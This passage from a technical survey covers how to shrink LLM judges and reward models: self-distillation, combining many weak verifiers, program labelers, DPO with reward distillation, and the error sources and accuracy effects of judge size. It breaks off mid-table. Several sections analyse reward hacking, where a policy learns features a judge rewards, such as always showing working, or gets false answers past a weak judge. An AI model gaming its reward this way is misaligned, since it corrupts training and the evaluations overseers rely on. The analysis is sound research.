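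A developer without a stronger teacher can use the small judge as its own teacher by giving it extra information. Hong and colleagues used preference data in which annotators had explained each choice in a sentence or two. The student wrote a critique without seeing the explanation, and the same model acted as the teacher when shown the explanation. In one case, where the annotator had complained that a text was difficult to read, the student's probability was split among criteria, while the teacher put almost all of its probability on "Readability".

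The passages that named and defined criteria made up 17% of the tokens in the critiques but 44% of the loss. However, Hong and colleagues suspected that training on the positions where the explanation most reduced the teacher's uncertainty about the next token would mainly teach the student to repeat particular phrases. They therefore discarded the 70% of positions with the largest reductions and trained on the rest.

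The resulting 4B judge averaged 79.0% on two benchmarks, compared with 76.1% for the same model after reinforcement learning on verdicts. The 30B judge averaged 82.5%, compared with 80.3%. Discarding positions was essential at the larger size, where self-distillation on every position reached only 80.2%. The gains were largest on matters of judgement. The 30B judge improved from 74.1% to 80.5% on chat but did worse on one mathematics test, where only correctness counts. The 4B judge also beat a 49B reasoning judge from NVIDIA, which averaged 77.2%, so a small judge can gain a lot from a few sentences of explanation, provided they give the real reason for the choice.

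Hong and colleagues had the 30B versions of these judges pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference texts. The self-distilled judge's picks won 63.2% of the comparisons, against 55.6% for the picks of the judge trained on verdicts. Hong and colleagues did not train a policy against these judges.

### Many judges or programs as the teacher

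A small judge inherits many of its teacher's errors, so a developer may do better to start with a more accurate teacher. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built a teacher called Weaver by combining 33 reward models and prompted judges of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their rates of picking a correct answer differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gave the less accurate ones too much weight. When the weights were learned from plentiful correct labels, the combined judge picked a correct answer up to 11.2 points more often than the plain average did.

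Weaver estimates the weights with very few labels, by looking at how often the judges agree. In the simplest case, the judges err independently and are equally reliable on right and wrong answers. Two judges with accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ then agree with probability

$$a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If all three are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. Weaver solves a more general version of this problem, in which each judge has a separate accuracy for right and wrong answers. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the data, mainly to estimate what share of the answers are right.

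The method's main weakness is its assumption of independence. If most of the judges favour long answers, they will agree because of that shared bias, and the method will wrongly count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Running 33 judges on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model on Weaver's combined scores. This model reads a question and an answer together and outputs a score, using up to 99.97% less compute than the full set of judges.

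*Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025) reports the accuracy of its distilled judge in two ways. The abstract says that the judge keeps "up to" 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy, which averaged 87.7%. The loss would then be about 1.1 percentage points, though "up to" suggests that this is a best case. A figure says that the judge keeps 98.2% of Weaver's gains. Weaver improved on taking a 70B model's first answer by 14.5 points, so that loss would be about 0.3 points. Either way, the loss is small for a judge that fits on a laptop.

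These results come from choosing among sampled answers, which exploits a judge's errors much less than reinforcement learning does. A developer training a policy could reasonably keep the full set of judges for occasional checks.

Huang and colleagues replaced the teacher's individual verdicts with short Python programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 of them, each scoring answers by a measurable feature, such as whether consecutive passages stay on the same topic. The team tuned the programs on a few hundred labelled pairs, kept the most accurate ones and combined their votes by a method similar to Weaver's. The programs then labelled 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, and the team trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels. For comparison, they trained the same model on the GPT-4 labels that came with the datasets.

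| Dataset | Labels | Cost of labels | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM | Programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The program labels cost about a fiftieth as much as the GPT-4 labels and produced reward models that scored 3.6 and 4.1 percentage points higher on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. On the datasets' own test questions, the reward models trained on GPT-4 labels scored 5.0 and 7.5 points higher. Part of that advantage may come from tests that use GPT-4's preferences as the correct answers.

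The RewardBench gains start from a very low base. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, all four reward models scored 30% to 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. None of them looks ready to train a policy. The saving depends on GPT-4's price. At the rate Chang and colleagues quote for GPT-5, 20,000 labels would cost about $43, roughly six times as much as the programs, though the tasks differ in length.

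One advantage of programs over a neural teacher is that a developer can read and edit them. Huang and colleagues found that adding rich formatting to one of two equally good answers changed the programs' verdict in 23% of cases. After a coding agent removed bonuses for features such as numbered lists and bullet points, the share fell to 14%, but the formatted answer's win rate rose from 49% to 53%.

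### Distilling a reward model into the policy

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024), "reward model distillation" means training the policy itself to match a reward model's score differences, not training a small judge. This is meant to repair a weakness in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

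DPO treats the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as its reward. For a pair in which the annotator chose A, the policy's implicit score difference and the loss are

$$\Delta_\pi = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)\,\pi_{\text{init}}(B)}{\pi(B)\,\pi_{\text{init}}(A)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_\pi)$$

This is the same hard-label loss applied to the policy. Most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows towards infinity. The parameter $\beta$ can slow this growth but cannot stop it.

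The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Suppose the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B both start at 10%, and training cuts A to 1% and B to 0.001%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41, although A has become ten times less likely. The probability they lose can go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, policies that give the preferred answers almost no probability can still minimise the loss.

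Their remedy is to train an ordinary reward model first and fit the policy to its score differences:

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \big(r_A - r_B - \Delta_\pi\big)^2$$

The target is now finite. If the reward model is 60% sure of A, its scores for A and B differ by 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, training should then multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 58. This factor is large for such a weak preference because a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from its starting point. At $\beta = 1$ the factor would be 1.5.

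The quality of a finite target depends on the reward model that produces it, so Fisch and colleagues also tried a pessimistic version, which optimises the policy for the least favourable of several plausible reward models. They tested the methods on summaries with a gold judge, varying from 20% to 80% the share of training pairs in which the longer summary was preferred. Distillation did about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and clearly better when they were biased, especially in the pessimistic version.

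There is less reason to use a small reward model when the developer has a fixed set of answers and needs to score each one only once, before training begins. A reward model much larger than the policy may then be practical. But the policy gets no scores for the new answers it would write during training.

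## What a smaller judge cannot represent or check

A distilled judge may give an answer the wrong score for four reasons: the teacher may be wrong, the network may be too small to compute what the teacher computes, it may have seen too few examples to learn what it could compute, or the labels may be noisy. Adding parameters helps when the network is too small and often when examples are scarce, but it does little about a mistaken teacher or noisy labels.

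### Four sources of error

For a single answer, let $r^*$ be the true score and $t$ the teacher's score, averaged over repeated requests. Let $s_\infty$ be the score from the best possible network of the small judge's size, trained on unlimited labels from the teacher. Let $s_n$ be the score from a network of that size trained on $n$ labels without noise, and $\hat{s}$ the score from the actual judge. Then

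$$\hat{s} - r^* = \underbrace{(t - r^*)}_{\text{teacher's error}} + \underbrace{(s_\infty - t)}_{\text{network's limits}} + \underbrace{(s_n - s_\infty)}_{\text{too few examples}} + \underbrace{(\hat{s} - s_n)}_{\text{label noise}}$$

The parts of a small judge's error can cancel. Suppose the true score is 2.0, the teacher gives 2.6, and the other three scores are 2.1, 1.8 and 1.9, the last being the small judge's. The successive errors are +0.6, −0.5, −0.3 and +0.1, which sum to −0.1, so the small judge is closer to the true score than its teacher is. This may be how How2Judge avoided 7 of GPT-5's errors, but the errors may not cancel on other answers.

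| Source of error | How to estimate it | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | Compare the teacher with people or a program | None, and the copy may reproduce the errors more faithfully |
| Network's limits | Train a larger network on the same plentiful labels | Reduces it |
| Too few examples | Train on half the labels and see how much accuracy drops | Often reduces it |
| Label noise | Ask the teacher for the same label several times | None directly, and a large network can memorise noisy labels |

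The estimates overlap because a larger network may also learn more from each example. If the small judge's accuracy has stopped rising with more labels and a larger network still does better, the small network's limits are the more likely explanation.

A teacher can often be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed GPT-4's reference answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges fine-tuned on human evaluations also inherit the labellers' biases and inconsistencies. Inconsistencies average out as the dataset grows, but a bias that the labellers share remains and acts like a teacher's error.

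### When a judge learns a cheap feature

A small judge can score most answers correctly while relying on the wrong feature. Suppose it should accept correct answers to mathematics problems but has learned to accept any answer that shows its working. It may still be right about 90 of the policy's first 100 answers, because in those answers working is shown only when the answer is correct. Training then teaches the policy to show working every time, without making it any better at mathematics.

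| Type of answer | Judge's verdict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, shows working | Accepts, rightly | 45 | 50 |
| Wrong, no working | Rejects, rightly | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong, shows working | Accepts, wrongly | 5 | 50 |
| Correct, no working | Rejects, wrongly | 5 | 0 |

Before training, the judge is right about 90 of 100 answers and wrong about the other ten. After training, its accuracy is 50%. It now accepts all the answers instead of half of them, but the share that are correct has not changed. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, has risen from 10% to 100%.

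The real outcome could be better, because writing out the steps often helps a model reach the right answer. It could also be worse, because correct and incorrect steps earn the same reward, so the policy could drift towards whichever is easier to write.

The same judge would be useful for filtering the first 100 answers. It accepts 50, of which 45 are correct, so filtering raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90%. The damage comes from training, which makes a rare kind of mistake common. Selection has limits too. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a judge picks from k sampled answers using a rule that differs from the truth. Increasing k always helps if the difference is small, but if it is large, increasing k past some point makes the chosen answer worse.

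A small network is especially likely to rely on an easy feature, such as whether an answer shows working, instead of checking the mathematics. Suppose the judge outputs a probability that the answer is correct, and training uses the logarithmic loss. Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. If the easy feature matches the label in 90 of every 100 examples, relying on it with 90% confidence cuts the loss to 0.33. Reducing the loss further requires checking the mathematics, and if the network can't do that, more labels of the same kind won't help. A larger network might be able to, but only the other ten examples in each hundred would train it to do so. Adding many wrong answers with working to the training set would provide more of those examples, and would expose a judge that can't check the mathematics.

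In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) read more than 100 cases in which a model had revised an answer after a judge criticised it. Judges gave high scores to answers with mistakes because, for example, the answers were easy to follow, and they criticised fully correct answers over small points of style.

Average accuracy is therefore weak protection. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that averages can hide systematic failures. Its protocol sets a much stricter condition for using a model as a checker, which is that the chance of passing a false claim must stay below a limit that holds for every strategy the examined model might use. The invented judge has a false-positive rate of 10% for the starting policy, but no limit below 100% would hold for every policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning explores only some of the possible strategies,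 so a developer can get by with less than this guarantee, but training favours the strategies that score well, including any that get false claims past the judge.

### What a single score cannot express

Some errors would remain even if the judge were as large as its teacher and had unlimited data, because a reward model's scores always form a consistent ranking, even when preferences do not.

Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Political theorists call this cycle the Condorcet paradox.

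Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds preference requires a score difference of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The three differences would have to add up to 2.08, but for any scores

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

With equal data on all three pairs, the best fit gives every answer the same score, which is fairly harmless because the group has no favourite. Uneven data cause more trouble. If the dataset only compares A with B and B with C, the reward model will predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when the true share is a third.

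A judge that reads two answers together and picks one can represent the cycle, but reinforcement learning still needs one number for each answer. Under NVIDIA's circular comparison method, each of these three answers would win one comparison and lose the other, so all three would get about the same reward.

Averaging over people who disagree is probably the more common problem. Suppose 70% of labels favour a short answer over a detailed one. The best-fitting score difference is 0.85 whether everyone leans slightly towards short answers or 70% of people always want them and 30% always want detail. Always giving the short answer may be reasonable in the first case, but in the second it fails the same 30% of people every time. A larger judge could estimate the 70% more precisely, but it still couldn't distinguish the two groups unless the prompt contained some clue about who was asking.

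Disagreement among raters also distorts the choice of judge. Developers often combine several ratings into one "correct" label and choose the judge that agrees with it most often. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), this can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for disagreement. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) instead trains judges to predict the whole distribution of human ratings, which works like a soft label but needs several ratings per item. Even with a larger judge, the developer still has to decide whose preferences count when turning that distribution into a reward.

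### Why checking can be easier than producing

The usual defence of a small judge is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) explains that a correct answer must satisfy every constraint in the problem, so a checker can reject a candidate as soon as it finds one violation. For example, a completed Sudoku grid with two sevens in the same row is wrong, however hard the puzzle was.

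The paper assumes that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and supports this by noting that most people believe P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The conjecture concerns exact procedures and has no bearing on whether a neural network can recall a date. The paper also assumes that language models detect explicit constraints but miss implicit or complicated ones, which would weaken a model's checking as well as its solving.

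Checking an answer often takes little computation because the answer comes with extra information. *A Verifier Hierarchy* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether one string of letters is a rotation of another, as "eabcd" is of "abcde". For strings of 1,000 letters, trying every rotation takes up to a million comparisons. If someone supplies the number of places to rotate, 1,000 comparisons are enough. If the answer is only "yes, it is a rotation", the checker has to do the search itself. Faster algorithms can narrow this gap, but the same principle applies to judges.

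Showing every step of a proof helps a smaller judge, since it can check one step at a time without having to come up with the proof. Small errors still accumulate, and a judge that wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps will reject about 40% of correct 50-step proofs. If the judge sees only a final answer, it may have to solve the whole problem itself, and then it has no advantage over the policy.

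An obscure fact gives a judge even less to check. If the question is when a small town built its bridge, a judge can reject "2090" without knowing the town, but to choose between 1911 and 1914 it has to know the date or look it up. Skill at reasoning doesn't supply the missing knowledge. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 80.5% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, but correctly answered only 18.9% of the factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. Prompting it to begin with a direct answer raised this to 20.7%, so the long reasoning had slightly lowered its accuracy. A judge built on such a model would have few of these facts to check answers against, though the experiment did not involve judging.

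Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the argument by having 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge one another's solutions. Checking was easiest relative to solving on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. The advantage was smaller on tests of scientific, social and everyday knowledge, where a judge needs essentially the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. It was also smaller on matrix multiplication. A program can check a matrix product quickly by multiplying both sides by a random vector, but a language model reading the answer apparently gets no such benefit.

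### Larger judges and wrong answers

Among the 21 instruction-tuned models that Lu and colleagues compared by size, larger judges were more accurate and rejected fewer correct answers. False-positive rates changed less consistently with size, but often rose. This matters for training because a policy can hack its reward by producing wrong answers that the judge accepts.

Two judges can be equally accurate even if the answers one accepts are more often correct. Suppose a policy gets 60% of its answers right. One judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and 37.5% of the wrong ones, while another accepts 80% and 15%. Both are 82% accurate, but 79% of the answers the first accepts are correct, compared with 89% for the second. Lu and colleagues subtract the policy's own accuracy from this share and call the result the *verifier gain*, here 19 and 29 percentage points. It estimates how much a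 policy would improve if it kept generating answers until the judge accepted one.

Judges also accepted more wrong answers when those answers resembled their own. For recent reasoning models, the gains from judging were largest when judge and policy came from different model families and close to zero when a model judged itself. One reason may be that these models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its solutions and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Meta started Llama 2's reward models from the policy's own checkpoints so that they would share the policy's knowledge. This may help a judge recognise what the policy knows, but a judge that shares the policy's habits is also more likely to accept its mistakes. Lu and colleagues used prompted judges, and preference training might weaken the effect.

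How well a judge detects errors depends on the policy's skill as well as its own. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as both solvers and judges on about 4,400 problems. Judges recognised correct answers more often on easy problems, but their ability to spot wrong answers did not clearly vary with difficulty. They found strong solvers' wrong answers harder to detect than weak solvers'. If the same holds within a single training run, a frozen judge will miss a growing share of the policy's errors as the policy improves, even if the policy never learns to exploit it. The study suggests this effect but doesn't demonstrate it, because it compared different models rather than one model during training.

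*Variation in Verification* found that a larger judge did not always help. A judge's ability to solve problems correlated closely with its ability to check solutions when the problems were of medium difficulty, but less regularly when they were easy or hard. With strong solvers, or on very easy or very hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could replace GPT-4o as the judge with little loss, because neither judge improved the results much.

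### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues asked whether a judge can assess answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the team added 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The team discarded the 14% of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the rest, and each judgment was the majority of five verdicts.

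The table shows how closely each judge agreed with human verdicts on single answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It separates the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
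|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge was close to chance when judging responses to questions it couldn't answer itself. Larger judges did little better on such questions. Size helps mainly by increasing the number of questions a judge can answer, but the increase isn't consistent. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B both answered 46.3% of the finance questions correctly, while Yi 1.5 34B answered 36.3%.

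The questions a judge answers incorrectly may also be harder to grade in general. But giving the judge a human-written reference answer restored most of the agreement, so missing knowledge probably explains much of the drop in agreement. Some subsets are small, with margins of error above 0.1, so small differences between judges mean little.

Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.56 with a reference on questions it had got wrong, while GPT-4o scored 0.46 without one on questions it had got right. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it suggests that a developer with a limited budget may gain more from buying references than from paying for a larger judge.

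The references must be correct. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions it couldn't answer, agreement fell from 0.30 without a reference to 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. Having a judge solve the problem first can therefore make its verdict worse. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement across the five judges was 0.61 with its human-checked answers as references, 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. A large model could therefore write the references once, before training, and people could check them instead of writing their own.

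These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer more of the questions, but a newer test suggests that the weakness has not disappeared. Knowlytix reports, in a summary of its own research, that it used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge answers to 454 questions about financial documents. The judge accepted 40.4% of wrong answers when it saw neither the document nor the correct answer, 31.7% with the full document, and 7.1% with the correct answer and strict instructions. The exact figures may be unreliable because the summary gives few details and the company was testing its own evaluation framework.

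### Judge size against generator size

JETTS, the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, bears more directly on size than Krumdick and colleagues' finding, which concerns what a judge knows. It tests ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion, in mathematics, coding and instruction following. In the reranking test, the generator writes ten answers to each prompt, including the *greedy* answer, which takes the most probable token at every step. The judge usually compares all 45 pairs and picks the answer that wins most often.

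The benchmark measures how much of the possible improvement over the greedy answer the judge achieves:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Here $p$ is the average performance of the chosen answers, and the oracle always picks the best of the ten. If greedy answers are right 60% of the time, the oracle's choices 80% and the judge's 62%, then $h$ is 0.1. A negative value means that the developer would do better to use the greedy answer without running the judge.

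On mathematics, judges helped more as their size increased relative to the generator's. When the judge was about a tenth of the generator's size, such as an 8B judge with a 70B generator, average helpfulness was negative. Average helpfulness was positive at every size ratio on instruction following and negative at every ratio on coding, where a relatively larger judge made no difference. Training a model as a judge could also make it worse at judging code. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model, prompted to judge code, did about as well as the greedy answer, while specialised judges of similar size did worse.

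The ratio rises when the judge is larger, but also when the generator is smaller and therefore usually weaker. Comparing two sizes of the same judge separates these effects better. Averaged over all the tasks, Skywork-Critic scored 0.039 at 8 billion parameters and 0.177 at 70 billion. SFR-Judge scored 0.035 and 0.171 at the same sizes, but its 12-billion-parameter version scored only 0.013.

On RewardBench, the two Skywork judges are only about 4 percentage points apart. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. JETTS takes all the answers to a prompt from one generator, which makes style much less useful. Reinforcement learning also compares answers from a single policy, so the larger gap on JETTS is probably the better guide for choosing a judge.

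A judge with a helpfulness below zero may still be useful as a reward. Picking at random scores −0.193 on average, so a judge near zero still provides information about which answers are better. Training may be able to use that information even though the greedy answer was a better choice than the judge's pick.

A small reward model can outperform a much larger judge. In one JETTS test, the judge chooses between partial solutions as the generator writes them. The best score, 0.195, came from a 7-billion-parameter *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of a mathematical solution. The best 70B judge scored 0.138. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the partial solutions were too unlike the complete answers on which the other judges had trained.

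## Measuring the accuracy lost, and what that accuracy predicts

The usual measure of a judge is its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs on which it picks the answer labeled as better. The accuracy lost in distillation is the teacher's accuracy minus the small judge's, measured on the same pairs. How much a loss of a few points matters depends on how it affects the policy, and the evidence on that is less clear than the evidence on size.

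### Accuracy by size, data and base model

Larger judges are usually more accurate if nothing else changes. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, each doubling of size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. *RewardBench* (2024) tested public reward models of 400 million to 70 billion parameters. Within the Tülu and Qwen-Chat families, where the training data stayed the same across sizes, scores rose clearly with size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that its judges improved along a power law in computation, with a correlation close to 0.99. But computation grows with both the network and the data, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of data on such a curve.

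*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, with reference labels from people, other models or benchmark criteria. It tested several judges on a quarter of the pairs, before and after fine-tuning them on the rest.

| Judge | Prompted only | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuned, all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% |
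| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 68.5% |

Without fine-tuning, the 27B judge is 7.0 points more accurate than the 4B judge, or about 2.5 points per doubling in model size. After fine-tuning on all the training labels, the gap is 2.7 points, or 1.0 per doubling. The fine-tuned 4B judge is more accurate than the 27B judge without fine-tuning. The two Skywork judges in the previous section differ by about 4 points on RewardBench over roughly three doublings, or about 1.3 points per doubling, which is in the same range.

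The 4B judge needed a lot of data to catch up: the full training set has about 37,500 pairs, and with 256 labels per dataset the judge was still 5.3 points behind. The test pairs also came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so some of the improvement may come from learning each dataset's conventions. In RM-Bench, for example, clear differences in style make the labels highly predictable. A judge that has learned such conventions may lose some of its advantage when it scores a new policy.

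A reward model's accuracy also depends on its base model. Before fine-tuning, Llama 4 Scout, an older mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion total parameters, was about as accurate as the 9B Qwen judge, and it gained much less from training. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that choosing a better base model could improve a reward model's performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. A developer who moves to a smaller judge can therefore lose accuracy because of its size and regain it from a newer base model, and comparing the two finished judges would show only the net change.

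### Correctness and style

A judge's size probably matters more for checking a solution than for recognising good style. On JETTS, for example, relatively larger judges helped more on mathematics, though not on coding. Cao and colleagues have indirect evidence from an experiment in which they had judges of 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters compare answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity or level of detail.

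When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, after the team excluded two judges that were strongly swayed by the order of the answers. Agreement was 91.5% on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Agreement was not low on every attribute related to accuracy, since it was 89.2% on which answer hallucinated more. There is also a selection effect, because if two judges give correctness a lot of weight, disagreeing about it would lead them to prefer different answers.

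Still, the high agreement on most attributes suggests that a small judge often assesses them much as a large one does but weights them differently. That is easier to correct than a lack of knowledge. Cao and colleagues left the judges unchanged and fitted new weights for the 87 attributes to each dataset's labels, which raised average accuracy across 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels per dataset, the 4B judge reached 67.8%, two points higher than with fine-tuning. But asking about 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 queries per pair, far too many for reinforcement learning. They also tested versions with six attributes, which would need twelve queries per pair.

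### What a point of accuracy buys

A simple model shows what these percentages are worth when a judge picks the best of several answers. Suppose that the true quality of a policy's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution, and that the judge's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. For two random answers, the difference in score and the difference in quality have the same correlation, and the chance that the two differences have the same sign is

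$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \sin\!\big(\pi (A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

Here $A$ is the judge's accuracy. An accuracy of 75% means a correlation of 0.71, and 80% means 0.81.

Suppose we keep the answer that the judge scores highest out of $n$. On average, its score is $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Its true quality averages only $\rho\, m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, because part of the high score is due to chance.

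| Accuracy | Correlation | Gain, best of 4 | Gain, best of 16 | Gain, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of the quality of the policy's own answers. An answer 1.25 standard deviations above the mean is better than 89% of what the policy writes, and one 1.43 above is better than 92%. A developer using the 75% accurate judge would need to sample about 29 answers to match the gain from using the 80% accurate judge with 16.

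Under this model, if doubling a 7B reward model raises its accuracy from 75% to 76.8%, in line with Stiennon and colleagues' trend, the gain from best-of-16 rises by about 0.07 standard deviations. With a 70B policy, the larger reward model adds about 9% to the operations needed to write and score the answers. Getting the same improvement by sampling more would take about 20 answers instead of 16, which adds 25%. Enlarging the reward model therefore takes less compute than sampling more, though the improvement is small.

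Real judges make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers, so the real gains grow more slowly than in the table and can eventually reverse. The formula also requires accuracy against the truth, whereas developers measure accuracy against labels, which can be wrong. Suppose 80% of the labels are right and the wrong ones are unrelated to the judge's errors. A judge that is truly 80% accurate will then score 68%, and one that is truly 75% accurate will score 65%, so the label errors lower both scores and shrink the gap between them from 5 percentage points to 3.

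### Agreement across prompts and choices within a prompt

In the normal model, the correlation also equals the share of the possible improvement that a judge achieves, where 0% means choosing at random and 100% means always choosing the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) calls this share *recovery* and shows that the wrong correlation predicts it badly.

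GPT-5 gave scores from 0 to 100 to four answers for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Three answers came from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. Recovery was 21.0%, less than half of the roughly 47% expected from that correlation. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

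Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get poor answers from every model and others get good ones. A judge can track these differences well without being able to tell four answers to the same prompt apart. When Landesberg removed each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

Ties account for some of the remaining shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 66.5% of the time. It was right on 67.6% of the pairs where both its scores and the reference scores differed, but its accuracy was only 55.2% if an unresolved tie counts as a coin flip. The formula above predicts a recovery of 53% from the first accuracy figure and 16% from the second. A developer who leaves ties out of the accuracy count will therefore greatly overestimate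 how useful the judge is.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly worked much better than asking it to score each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. These pairs included 500 easy ones that inflate the result, and Landesberg found that the advantage did not always hold in best-of-4 tests with a limited number of judge calls.

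A reward model that outputs a precise number rarely produces ties, but high agreement between prompts can overstate its accuracy just as much. GRPO subtracts each group's average score and DPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the judge's ability to tell hard prompts from easy ones does not help train the policy. Landesberg did not train policies, but the same reasoning implies that developers should measure accuracy within prompts, on answers from the policy they intend to train.

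### Whether a larger judge trains a better policy

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, then used each to train a 9B policy with PPO. The policy wrote either 4 or 16 answers per prompt.

| Test | Before training | 9B judge, 4 answers | 32B judge, 4 answers | 9B judge, 16 answers | 32B judge, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
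| MATH (mathematics) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 52.8 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
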